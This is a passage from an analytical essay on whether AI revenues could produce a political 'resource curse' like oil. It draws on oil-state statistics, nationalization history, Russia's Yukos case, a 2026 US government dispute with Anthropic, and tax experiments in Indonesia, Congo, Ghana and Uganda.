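In *The Resource Curse Exorcised* (2013), Brock Smith studied countries that were not rich in resources until a major discovery after 1950. Their incomes and education levels rose and infant mortality fell, but their democratic institutions got worse. Living standards in Oman likewise rose without people gaining more say over their government.

### Which threats oil protects autocrats from

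An autocracy can be replaced by a democracy or by another autocracy, for example when officers overthrow a king and set up a junta. In *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival*, Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2013) analyzed these two outcomes separately. Once they accounted for differences between countries that don't change over time, they found that more oil income made a switch to another autocracy less likely but did not make democratization less likely. Oil income also increased military spending, which they suggest may deter coups.

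This fits poorly with the rentier effect. If oil mainly protects a ruler from his own generals, low taxes and contented citizens may explain little of how it keeps him in power. Lall re-estimated these results too, for 280 autocratic regimes in 140 countries, and found that rising oil income reduced both kinds of risk. However, the effect on democratization only just met the loosest conventional threshold for statistical significance, and neither effect appeared in data from before 1981.

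There is fairly good evidence that since about 1980 oil has helped autocracies last, but less agreement about why. The reason matters for AI because a ruler who buys officers' loyalty with oil money still depends on them. The oil data don't measure what would happen if AI made the officers unnecessary.

### The Gulf monarchies

Smith and Waldner think that the political resource curse is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, where it resulted from particular historical events, and that researchers have mistaken this regional pattern for a global one. Since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have become democratic. Those in Southeast Asia have either clearly democratized or remained firmly dictatorial, and most of those in Africa made some progress toward democracy before stalling or slipping back. Indonesia and Mexico had plenty of oil and long-lived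 authoritarian governments, yet both became democracies around the end of the twentieth century.

Smith and Waldner's main statistical objection is survivorship bias. If oil helped a few tiny monarchies become separate countries, while larger neighbours absorbed similar monarchies without oil, a dataset of countries would contain the oil-rich monarchies but not the ones they should be compared with. Oil would then appear to have made small desert states autocratic. When they correct for this bias, they no longer find evidence of a curse.

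The objection is serious because so many of the countries with the highest oil production per person are Gulf states. Andersen and Ross list eleven countries that produced more than 500 dollars of oil per person in 1970. Six of them are Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar, Oman and the United Arab Emirates. These six are neighbours ruled by hereditary families, so counting them as independent tests overstates the evidence.

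But these are also the countries that come closest to living entirely on rent, so excluding them removes most of the cases that the theory of the rentier state was about. The curse might require very large rents or a Gulf monarchy, and it is very hard to tell which, because so few other countries have had rents on that scale. If very large rents are enough, any country that came to live on AI income would be at risk, but the statistics give little reason to worry about other countries if the cause lies in the history of Arabian ruling families.

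### After oil production peaks

If oil keeps autocrats in power, their hold should weaken when oil production falls. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, tested this on 36 countries whose oil and gas production per person had peaked and then declined for at least ten years. They tracked each country's score on an index of electoral democracy from ten years before the peak to twenty years after it.

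Before the peak, these countries followed the average trend for the group. Ten years after the peak, 33 of the 36 had gained relative to that trend, and after 15 years the average gain was about 9 points on a 100-point scale, with a wide margin of error (roughly 3 to 15 points). Countries that peaked after 1980 gained about 13 points. Those that peaked earlier gained less, and their gain could have been due to chance. Government revenue fell by about 10 percent of GDP within ten years of the peak. Pro-democracy protests increased and elections became more competitive, but state violence did not rise.

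This is the rentier effect in reverse, and it is hard to explain if oil has no political influence. However, the gains are relative to other oil producers. Andersen and colleagues also compared the countries that peaked after 1980 with countries that had no oil. Before the peak, the oil producers had been falling further behind in democracy. Afterwards the gap stopped growing, but the oil producers remained much less democratic.

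Some of the gains also have obvious explanations other than oil. Hungary is among the countries that gained most, and it became a democracy when communism collapsed across Eastern Europe. The United States is on the same list, although oil never paid for most of its government. Removing any single country barely changes the average, and neither does removing 13 countries where a coup, war or other upheaval happened close to the peak. But many things besides a decline in oil can affect a country over a twenty-year window.

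The finding matters for a government that loses its AI rents, perhaps because competitors drive down the price of AI. Like an oil state that runs short of money, it could go back to taxing its people, but only if they still earned enough to tax. If cheap AI had also destroyed most wages, the government would be poorer but would need its citizens no more than before.

### Oil in established democracies

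Studies disagree about how oil affects existing democracies. In Ross's summary, one group finds that oil makes them more stable, a second finds no effect, and a smaller third group finds that it stabilizes rich democracies with strong institutions but endangers poorer ones with weaker institutions. Smith and Waldner think oil has helped some new democracies to consolidate, and they mention Venezuela, where oil revenue arguably sustained democracy for decades.

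Lall reached a more pessimistic conclusion by reanalyzing a study by Kevin Morrison. Morrison had concluded that non-tax revenue stabilizes both dictatorships and democracies, but the study left out 82 countries because their data were missing. With those countries restored, revenue from state-owned companies, the main form in which governments receive oil rents, still helped dictatorships survive but was associated with a greater risk of breakdown in democracies. Again, neither result held before 1981.

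Lall suggests that oil may endanger only poor democracies. This is based on Ross's 2012 data, in which oil significantly increased the risk of breakdown in democracies with a GDP below 5,000 dollars per person but not in those above it. In Lall's version, however, the estimated effect is 0.12 for the poorer democracies and 0.13 for the richer ones. The estimate for the richer group is three times as uncertain because rich democracies hardly ever break down, so the data contain too few failures to show whether oil endangers them.

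The best evidence that established democracies escape harm comes from *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019), which uses synthetic controls to study 12 countries. Masi and Ricciuti estimated what would have happened in each country without the oil discovery, using a weighted mix of other countries that together had followed a similar path before it. They then repeated the analysis for each comparison country, as if it had made the same discovery, to check that gaps of the same size didn't appear by chance.

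They chose the peak of oil discoveries as the event to study, the point after which a country finds less new oil each year. They expected rulers to then start keeping others away from the remaining oil, unless democratic institutions stopped them. On average, democracy was 8 percent lower than in the synthetic comparison. India and Colombia, which were already quite democratic, showed no significant change. Democracy in Gabon was also unharmed, because a period of political reform followed the country's peak.

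This need not contradict the finding that countries become more democratic after oil production peaks. Production can keep rising for many years after discoveries peak, so a government may be collecting more oil money than ever in the period Masi and Ricciuti examined. A more serious weakness is that the favourable result for democracies depends on very few countries. India has also never depended on oil income, so its experience is of limited use in predicting what would happen to a democracy that did.

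Oil may help whoever is in office, whatever the political system, which could explain the mixed results. Studies within countries mostly find that windfalls help elected politicians stay in power. Lall describes how Ross used this idea in 2012 to explain why some democracies fail. In Ross's account, a government with plenty of oil money can cut taxes and spend more, then use its popularity to remove the limits on its power. A democracy with strong courts and a free press might only re-elect its leaders more often, while a weaker one might stop being a democracy.

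### What the findings imply for AI rents

AI rents now arise largely in the United States and China. China is an autocracy, so the better-supported finding applies more directly to it. If AI income works like oil income, and the Chinese government can collect it, we should expect the regime to become somewhat more secure. But the oil evidence is mainly about autocracies that failed to democratize while others did. A similar AI effect might be invisible for decades, because it would consist of a transition that never happened, and nobody can be sure that one would have happened without the AI income.

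The United States is a rich, long-established democracy, and the evidence is weakest for such countries. These studies don't show whether one would remain a democracy if it collected large AI rents. No rich democracy has ever switched from relying mainly on taxes to relying mainly on rents. Norway comes closest, but it gets most of its public revenue from other sources. If the incumbency explanation is right, the early signs in the United States would be that presidents and members of Congress become harder to defeat because they have more money to give away, and that the institutions that check them weaken.

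AI might also protect democracy by making people richer. In Ross's data on democratic breakdowns, higher income per person strongly reduces the risk of breakdown. Oil also raises incomes in at least some countries, so researchers have debated whether this benefit offsets oil's direct harm to democracy. Ross cites one study suggesting that it could, and others that find the harm to be larger. But the evidence that income protects democracy comes from countries where most people earned their money by working, and the effect may not extend to people whose income is a payment from the state.

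The statistics also depend on who receives the rent. The curse appears after governments took over their oil industries, whereas private companies own most of the leading AI systems. This pattern is weak evidence that AI rents would do little political damage to a country if the state didn't collect them, because it rests on a single break in the data at a time when much else was changing. It also leaves out what the companies might do with their money.

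### The limits of the evidence

Even on oil alone, more analysis of the same countries can settle only so much, because there are few dozen significant producers and the largest ones resemble each other. Researchers have measured resource wealth in dozens of ways, including exports as a share of GDP, production per person and government revenue, and Ross acknowledges that this makes it easy to choose a measure that gives the desired result. Exports are a particularly poor measure. The United States produced more oil per person than Nigeria but consumed it at home, so a study based on exports would count Nigeria as the oil-rich country. The best measure for the rentier effect would be the government's revenue from oil, but many governments conceal it.

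The difference between oil and AI is a harder problem, because every country in these datasets still needed human labour. The statistics can therefore show roughly what happens when a government no longer needs its citizens' taxes, but not what happens when it no longer needs their work.

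## Historical cases of private and state ownership

For much of the twentieth century, private companies collected most of the rent from oil in the developing world, much as private companies own most of the leading AI systems today. If oil became politically harmful only when governments took over those rents, private ownership might protect the United States from an AI version of the curse. But governments took over from the oil companies within about ten years. How likely the same is to happen to AI companies depends on why governments took the oil and what had stopped them earlier.

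### How governments took the oil rents

Until the late 1960s, seven companies dominated the world oil trade. Five were American (Mobil, Texaco, Gulf, and the companies later named Exxon and Chevron), and the other two were Royal Dutch Shell and Anglo-Iranian, later BP. According to Andersen and Ross, the seven colluded to control supply, and in nearly every exporting country they owned or controlled the local firms that pumped the oil. They also controlled most of the shipping and marketing, which let them choose which country they reported their profits in. They might record a barrel worth $3 abroad as exported at $2, and the host government could then tax only the profit at the lower price.

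Calling these companies private understates their ties to their home governments. The British government had held a majority of Anglo-Iranian's shares since 1914. When Iran nationalized the company's assets in 1951, Britain organized a boycott of Iranian oil, and two years later the British and American intelligence services helped overthrow the prime minister responsible. Other host governments could see that nationalization might lead to a boycott or a coup.

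By the early 1970s host governments were in a stronger position, because demand for oil was growing faster than new discoveries and exporters had begun to coordinate through their cartel, OPEC. They renegotiated contracts and took back parts of the companies' drilling areas. Then almost every oil exporter in the developing world seized foreign companies' assets, most often between 1973 and 1976. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that these seizures raised host governments' share of oil profits from half in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. Governments now sold the oil themselves through national oil companies, which many rulers used to hand out favours in secret.

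Ross dates the political harm from this period because most theories of the curse require the ruler to have the oil money. A ruler can't use profits that go to foreign shareholders to cut taxes or hire supporters. Ross and Andersen think autocratic oil states passed a financial threshold in the mid to late 1970s, which would explain the statistical break around 1980.

Applied to AI, the argument is reassuring as long as companies keep the rents. However, by the estimate Andersen and Ross cite, oil governments were already getting half the profits in the early 1960s, when the industry was privately owned and oil seems to have done little political harm. The US federal tax on company profits is 21 percent, so those governments took a larger share than the federal government now takes from an AI company.

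### Ownership or price

This history is hard to interpret because oil prices jumped in the same years, roughly quadrupling in 1973 and 1974 alone. Suppose the rent on a barrel rose from 3 dollars to 12 while the government's share rose from 50 to 98 percent.

| Government income per barrel | Share of 50% | Share of 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Rent of 3 dollars | 1.50 | 2.94 |
| Rent of 12 dollars | 6.00 | 11.76 |

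The change in ownership alone would have nearly doubled the government's income, while the price rise alone would have quadrupled it. On these numbers, most of the new money came from the price rise. A researcher who saw only the first and last figures, 1.50 and 11.76, could not tell which change had made the ruler harder to remove.

Comparing countries that nationalized early with countries that nationalized late would help. But the transfer of ownership often took five or ten years within a country, as the government bought into a local subsidiary, rewrote a contract and set up its own company. Andersen and Ross therefore chose not to use a separate nationalization date for each country.

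Oil prices collapsed in 1986 and stayed fairly low through the 1990s, while governments kept ownership of the oil. If price had been all that mattered, the curse should have faded. Yet between 1981 and 2002, mostly after the collapse, oil producers democratized at less than half the rate of other countries. This favours Ross's explanation, but only slightly, because oil was still more expensive in most of those years than before 1973, even after adjusting for inflation, and rulers had already built up their savings, armies and payrolls during the boom.

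The two causes were also connected. Once governments controlled production, they could jointly restrict it to keep the price up, so ownership affected the size of the rent as well as who received it. The same could happen with AI. Competing companies may undercut each other until little rent is left, as in the example of automated bookkeeping. A government that took over all the leading companies in its country could merge them and end the price war. It would then collect rents that had not existed under private ownership, and its own citizens would pay for them as customers.

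In most countries the state owns the oil in the ground, whoever pumps it, and a 1962 United Nations resolution affirmed that principle. Governments that nationalized oil could therefore claim to be taking back what was theirs. No comparable legal principle makes a trained AI model public property, though advocates of public ownership sometimes argue that everyone contributed to the training data.

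### Five oil states after the Soviet Union

The seven companies are an imperfect precedent for the United States because they were mostly foreigners in the countries where they pumped oil, while American AI companies are at home. The collapse of the Soviet Union provides a closer comparison, because five new countries with the same institutional past and plenty of oil or gas made different choices about who should own those resources.

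The political scientists Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal studied these five countries and concluded that resource wealth does harm through the ownership structure that leaders choose. They focused mainly on the fiscal regime, the rules by which a state taxes, spends and accounts for its money. *Oil and Growth in Transition Countries* (Brunnschweiler, 2009) summarizes their four types of ownership and the fiscal regime that goes with each.

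| Ownership | Who holds most shares and who runs production | Fiscal regime | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| State, with control | The state does both | Weak | Turkmenistan, Uzbekistan |
| State, without control | The state holds the shares, foreign companies manage | Hybrid | Azerbaijan |
| Private domestic | Domestic companies do both | Strong | Russia until 2005 |
| Private foreign | Foreign companies do both | Hybrid | Kazakhstan until 2004 |

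A weak fiscal regime has unstable, inefficient taxes, and its officials have little reason to keep to a budget or publish one. When the state owns the oil company, officials can take money from it without passing a law, so powerful people have little reason to ask for a clear law. Turkmenistan, for instance, gave households free gas, water and electricity for about 25 years, which left people with no tax bill to dispute and no way to find out where the rest of the money went.

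Foreign owners want clear rules, but a foreign company can write stable terms into its own contract and leave the rest of the tax system unchanged. In Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan, foreign investors could also direct some of the oil money toward local development, where the governing elite had a reason to cooperate. The label "hybrid" refers to this mix of results.

Domestic private owners have more at stake in the country's laws. They can't rely on a foreign government or an international contract to protect them, and the government can't simply order a company it doesn't run to hand over money. Jones Luong and Weinthal argue that Russia's financial crisis of 1998 convinced the oil companies and the government that they depended on each other. The companies wanted predictable taxes and the government wanted them to stop hiding their profits, so they negotiated. Russia introduced a flat income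 tax of 13 percent in 2001, simplified its oil taxes the following year, and in 2004 set up a fund to save part of its oil revenue.

This case is the most encouraging precedent for private ownership of AI. The oil companies bargained with the government much as taxpaying lords bargained with English kings. If the same happened with AI, American AI companies would press for stable rules, and the limits they won on the government would also apply to how it treats everyone else.

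But a state can have a strong fiscal regime without an accountable government. None of the five countries became a stable democracy under any form of ownership. Oil can't be the whole explanation, because Belarus and Tajikistan, which have very little of it, are also autocracies. The comparison shows that ownership can affect how carefully a state handles its money, but it gives much less reason to think that private ownership makes rulers easier to remove.

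Brunnschweiler studied 27 formerly socialist countries between 1990 and 2006 and found, in her main estimates, that oil had contributed most to growth where the state owned and controlled it, with private domestic ownership second. This also counts against the economic part of the theory, since one might expect private domestic ownership to produce the best growth if it produces the best institutions. She advises against generalizing, because Russia was the only example of private domestic ownership and the period was short. She also found that countries with more oil grew faster but had more corruption and less democracy.

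*Property Rights, Oil and Income Levels* (Brunnschweiler and Valente, 2013) covers up to 68 oil countries from 1867 to 2008. In both democracies and autocracies, national income tended to be highest where foreign companies and domestic owners, public or private, exploited the oil jointly. By 2005, long after the nationalizations, domestic control over extraction was the main arrangement in only nine of 64 oil-producing countries. Governments had learned to let others run the wells while still taking much of the revenue. A small country that hosts a foreign company's data centres might try the same. But the study measures income, so it can't show whether such a partnership would make the government more answerable to its people.

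### Yukos

An obvious objection to Jones Luong and Weinthal is that Russia's private owners did not last. The owners' rise and fall included both things people fear from private ownership of AI.

In 1995 the Russian government was short of money, and President Boris Yeltsin looked likely to lose the next election. The government borrowed from a handful of bankers and pledged shares in state companies as security. When it failed to repay, the bankers got the shares very cheaply. Mikhail Khodorkovsky acquired the oil company Yukos this way. Several of the bankers then helped pay for Yeltsin's successful campaign in 1996, and for a few years the weak state depended on men who had grown rich from its oil.

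By 2003, during Vladimir Putin's presidency, Khodorkovsky was funding opposition parties. Police arrested him that October. The tax authorities then sent his oil company, Yukos, bills for back taxes that eventually exceeded 20 billion dollars. In December 2004 the government auctioned the company's main production unit, which the state oil company Rosneft soon acquired. In 2005 the state-controlled gas company Gazprom bought Sibneft, another large private producer. Brunnschweiler classifies Russia under state ownership with control from 2005.

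Beblawi had predicted that a few private holders of rent would either turn their wealth into political power or lose it to those who already had power. Both happened in Russia within ten years.

Much of Russia's fiscal regime survived, as defenders of the ownership theory can fairly point out. The government kept its flat tax for years and saved a great deal of oil money. But those savings helped Putin's increasingly autocratic government through the 2008 financial crisis and so made it more secure. The government had also used a tax claim to break up the company, so even a well-written tax code protects an owner only if a court will enforce it against the state.

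### Why rulers nationalize

State ownership usually makes an industry less efficient, so a ruler who only wanted the most revenue might do better to leave the experts in charge and tax them. In *Power Grab* (2020), the political scientist Paasha Mahdavi argues that rulers nationalize to stay in office. In *Authoritarianism and Nationalizing Natural Resources*, a review of *Power Grab*, Slaski (2021) identifies the book's main correction to earlier work as the finding that insecure rulers gain the most from nationalizing. They accept a less efficient industry in return for money they can immediately spend on buying off rivals and equipping the police.

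The oil record is harder to interpret if rulers in danger were the most likely to nationalize. If they then survived about as long as secure rulers who hadn't nationalized, a simple comparison would suggest that nationalization made no difference, even though it might have saved them. The statistics could therefore understate the effect of taking over the rents, which would favour Ross's view.

Slaski asks whether the theory applies to other industries and periods, and suggests that easily extracted rents in a capital-intensive industry may be what matters. AI is capital-intensive, but its rents are harder to extract. An oil field keeps producing after a badly run takeover, though less efficiently. The staff of an AI company can resign, and a model that nobody improves may be worth little after a year or two, so a ruler who seized such a company today might lose most of its value. This protection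 against seizure would weaken as AI did more of the research, and under full automation a seized company could carry on much as before.

He also doubts that governments could repeat the seizures of the 1970s, which often came with little compensation, because they would now face sanctions and stronger investment law. Those obstacles mostly protect foreign investors, whereas an American company depends on American law for protection from its own government. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes, so taking over companies as valuable as the leading AI developers would be extremely expensive.

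If Mahdavi is right, however, the leader most likely to take over an AI company would be one who feared losing office and thought controlling the company would help them keep it, so the price may not be the main consideration. Mahdavi's cases are mostly autocracies, so it isn't clear how far the argument applies to an elected president, who has other ways to fight for another term.

### What Washington did to Anthropic

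A government can also get much of what it wants from a company without owning it. In 2026 the American government used several powers short of ownership on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The basic facts are undisputed, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

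On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days. If it did not agree, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, and compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it.

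Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no defence contractor could do business with it, even on work unrelated to the military, so a company could lose its military contracts for using Claude to answer customers' questions. The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) temporarily blocked the measures in March, noting that the government had never before applied the supply-chain label to an American company.

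Two courts then reached opposite results. Both rulings could stand because the courts were considering separate designations under separate laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing the government. Records from the US District Court for the Northern District of California show that the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures it was supposed to justify. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any comparable AI model. Lin left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from other companies.

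The federal appeals court in Washington was more deferential. In April it declined to suspend the other designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A senior Pentagon official later announced that the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). On September 25 the court upheld the designation, with one of the three judges dissenting, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

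Meanwhile, a second dispute began on June 12, when Anthropic received an order under export-control law to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

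According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. It complied, but objected that the technique exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review.

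So an official letter was enough to take a company's best products off the market for more than two weeks. The seven oil companies at their height would have found it hard to imagine Kuwait or Venezuela doing the same to them, because they could rely on Washington and London for support. An American AI company has no government stronger than its own to appeal to.

Unlike the oil nationalizations, these powers brought the government no money. The June order cost Anthropic sales, and by the company's account the supply-chain label put contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more at risk. A government that wants to live on AI rents needs the companies to keep selling. Washington has shown that it can restrict how a company does business, but doing so reduces the profits it might tax.

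### Shares and revenue deals

A government that can forbid a sale can also raise money by charging for permission. In August 2025 the chip designers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, in return for export licences. That December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip there if the government received 25 percent.

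This is closer to an oil royalty than to a normal tax, since the company pays for access and owes the money whether or not it makes a profit. Its legal basis was doubtful because Congress had not voted on it and the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The lack of a vote matters more for the political resource curse than the percentage does. Parliaments gained much of their power by controlling taxation, and revenue that a president negotiates privately with a few companies avoids that control, even when the amounts are small.

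In August 2025 the government also agreed to take just under 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for 8.9 billion dollars, using grants it had already awarded or promised to the company. The agreement gave it no seat on the board. Intel had stopped paying dividends the year before, so the stake brought no regular income. Selling the shares for what the government paid would have covered less than one day of federal spending. Sanders's bill to give the public a half stake in the largest AI companies would go much further, but it has not become law.

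Some oil monarchies already own shares in leading AI developers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, put money into OpenAI in 2024, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic in 2025. Private ownership of AI companies in America does not prevent these rulers from living on AI rents. They can buy shares with oil money and receive the profits at home, where their subjects have no more say over investment income than over oil income. If the investments pay off, the rulers will also have less reason to prepare for the end of oil by taxing their people.

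### Private companies in China

Most of China's well-known AI developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, are private companies too. State funds have invested heavily in Chinese chipmakers, but the government can influence a company without owning a large stake. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats.

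A state can also exert control over a company without owning a stake in it. In October 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticized China's financial regulators in a speech. Less than two weeks later, regulators halted the stock-market listing of Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group, which would have raised more than 34 billion dollars and been the largest in history. Ma dropped out of public view for months.

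The Anthropic case resembles Ma's in that a prominent executive criticized government policy and the government then hurt the business. But Anthropic sued, won in one court within six months, and went on criticizing the government while it appealed in another. Ma had no similar chance in a Chinese court. Both companies were privately owned, so ownership can't explain the difference. Independent courts can explain it, along with a press that reports the case and a government that at least partly complies when it loses.

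China also shows that a state can gain control over AI without gaining much income from it. A 1 percent stake entitles the state to 1 percent of the profits, however much influence the board seat brings. The classic rentier state controlled the oil and also received the income from it. A state that used private companies' AI to watch its citizens but still funded itself by taxing them would be a different and less familiar problem, because it would still need their work.

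### Can private owners restrain the state?

The hopeful view is that private owners limit what a government can do. The two uses that Anthropic refused matter a great deal to citizens' freedom, and a state-owned developer could hardly have refused them. Anthropic lost government business but survived, and officials kept negotiating with it immediately after blacklisting it.

Anthropic's refusal had little practical force, however. The restrictions existed only in the contract, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used its model. One company's principles also offer little protection if its competitors will take the contract, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over his department.

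Competition between AI companies keeps rents low, which limits how much a government could collect from them, but it also lets the government replace a supplier that refuses its requests. A monopolist would earn enormous rents, be much harder to replace, and have the power to refuse requests that an elected government was entitled to make.

That last possibility is the basis of the opposing view, in which the owners themselves become rentiers and both the state and its citizens depend on them. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business, but objects when a supplier the military relies on keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. This is a difficulty even for those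 who oppose the blacklisting, because voters can remove a defence secretary who approves mass surveillance but not the head of an AI company who forbids it or later changes their mind.

So far, the state has clearly had more power than AI companies. Anthropic complied with the June order within hours. But governments have been dealing with companies they could do without for a while, though not easily. The Pentagon banned contractors from using Claude but required Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon itself for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. If AI systems ran the tax office and the police, and AI profits paid for both, a government could still punish one company among several, but shutting them all down would halt its own tax collection and policing and cut off the money that funds them.

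Private ownership therefore weakens the comparison with oil but doesn't invalidate it. At present it keeps most of the rent away from the American government, and the history of oil suggests, though it can't prove, that this matters. But private ownership is likely to be least secure when AI rents are largest. Oil companies lost their concessions when oil became valuable, and Putin didn't seize Yukos until it was valuable and its owner had become a political threat. However, American courts would make a seizure slower and more expensive, and AI companies earning such large rents would have more influence over the politicians who might order it.

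Citizens may gain little whether the companies or the government prevails. After 1998, Russia's oil companies and government negotiated tax reforms. Ordinary Russians benefited from the lower and simpler taxes, but they were not a party to the deal. When the government broke the companies' power a few years later, citizens had no way to hold anyone to the deal.

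## Village experiments and local studies of windfall revenue

If AI companies came to pay most of a country's taxes, its citizens might stop watching how the government spends the money. The rentier effect rests on a similar assumption, that people watch government spending less closely when the money didn't come from their own earnings. Most citizens would probably see revenue from a tax on AI companies as other people's money, even if the companies recovered part of it through higher prices.

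National statistics are a poor test of this assumption because they record what happened to governments but little about what citizens thought. Some researchers have instead run experiments on individuals, and others have compared towns in the same country that received different amounts of money.

### Villagers in Blora

Taxes might make people more vigilant because most people mind losing a dollar they earned more than missing out on one they never had. Taxpayers may also realize that the government depends on them, or feel that the budget is theirs.

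*How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (Paler 2012) describes an experiment in Blora, a poor farming district in Indonesia with oil and gas. In the three months before the district's 2010 election, canvassers visited 1,863 randomly chosen adults in 93 villages and paid them for their time. People in the windfall group earned 10,000 rupiah, about a dollar, and kept it. The canvasser then laid out another 10,000 rupiah to represent the district government's income per person and explained that 8,000 came from central government transfers, natural resources and other windfalls.

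People in the tax group earned 14,000 rupiah, but the canvasser took back 4,000 as a tax and added 6,000 from other sources to make up the government's budget. Everyone therefore ended up with 10,000 rupiah and saw a government with 10,000 to spend, so the groups differed only in where the government's money came from.

| Result | Windfall group | Tax group |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to learn more about how the district spends its budget | 76% | 81% |
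| Wants to learn more about what the district government is doing | 76% | 79% |
| Agrees that people should pay more attention to it | 91% | 90% |
| Returned a postcard about its performance | 79% | 78% |
| Average guess at the share of the budget that comes from taxes | 10% | 38% |

The 5-point difference in the first row is the clearest evidence for the theory. But only 71 percent of participants had wanted to learn more about the budget before the exercise, so interest rose in both groups, though less with the windfall than with the tax.

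The postcards are a better test because returning one meant walking about ten minutes to a mailbox. The tax did not change how many people returned them, but it did affect the message they sent, at least among the half of the sample that had received no new information about spending. In that half, the share asking for better government exceeded the share declaring themselves satisfied by 77 percentage points in the tax group and 71 in the windfall group.

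The other half learned that about 30 percent of the budget went to programmes and services for citizens; participants had guessed about 55 percent. This information raised interest in monitoring the budget by 7 points in the windfall group and 8 points in the tax group, slightly more than the tax itself did. It also eliminated the tax group's lead on the postcards. In the published version, *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), Paler concludes that people who knew how the government spent its money cared as much about misused windfalls as about misused taxes. A later check with the original data and code reproduced seven of eight claims from the article, according to FORRT's entry on it in a database of replications.

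Paler also asked why the tax had an effect. The tax group was no angrier with the government than the windfall group and felt no more powerful. Its members were a few points more likely to say that the budget belonged to citizens and that it mattered to their daily lives. But 77 percent of the windfall group also said that the money belonged to citizens, so the tax had little room to strengthen that belief.

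### Tax collectors in Kananga

Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, studied a real tax, which isn't much like handing back part of a researcher's payment. In 2016, in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the provincial government sent collectors door to door in a random selection of the city's 356 neighbourhoods to register homeowners and ask them for property tax. Almost nobody had paid the tax before, but 11.6 percent of owners in the visited neighbourhoods now did.

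Weigel's team later surveyed 2,913 residents of taxed and untaxed neighbourhoods. They could fill in an evaluation of the provincial government and take it to a box in the city centre, and most also received an invitation to a public meeting with officials. In the untaxed neighbourhoods, 16 percent submitted an evaluation or attended a meeting. The tax campaign raised that share by 5 percentage points, and the effect showed no sign of fading. This is stronger evidence than the survey answers from Blora, since the average participant gave up about a day's household income in fares and lost time.

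In the taxed neighbourhoods, 86 percent of participants had not paid the tax, and those who had paid were no more likely to participate than those who hadn't. That is hard to explain if people demand more from a government because they resent losing money to it. Weigel thinks bargaining is the best explanation. Once the government asked for money, residents had something to withhold. About a third of the comments at the meetings explicitly demanded better government in exchange for taxes. "Erosion threatens our neighborhoods, and the government does nothing," one person said, asking why they should pay.

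Weigel also found some support for a different explanation, that the collectors' visits convinced people the government had become more capable and was therefore worth talking to. If so, a government funded by AI rents might also increase participation by visibly repairing the roads. But people who had more contact with the collectors didn't participate more, which is evidence against this explanation.

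Weigel compared a tax with no tax, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have reacted to an oil or AI windfall. Together with Blora, it raises the question of why people are vigilant about public spending. If they are vigilant because they feel they own the budget, a government can encourage that feeling without taxing them, for instance by paying them a dividend as part-owners of the AI companies. But a dividend can't replace a tax if people are vigilant because they can refuse to pay. Under full automation they would have no earnings to tax, so only the AI companies could still bargain with the government by refusing to pay.

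### No difference in Ghana and Uganda

*On Revenues and Accountability* (de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues, 2018) provides the most direct evidence against the theory that people do more to monitor tax money than money from oil or foreign aid. In identical experiments in Ghana and Uganda, about half the participants took action to monitor the money, whatever its source. More than 500 members of parliament took part in a similar experiment, and they didn't expect voters to hold them to a higher standard over tax money either.

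*Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019) offers two explanations. People in developing countries may hardly notice much of the tax they pay, because it is value-added tax hidden in the price of goods. They may also feel that they own all public money, including oil revenue. The answers from Blora's windfall group fit the second explanation well.

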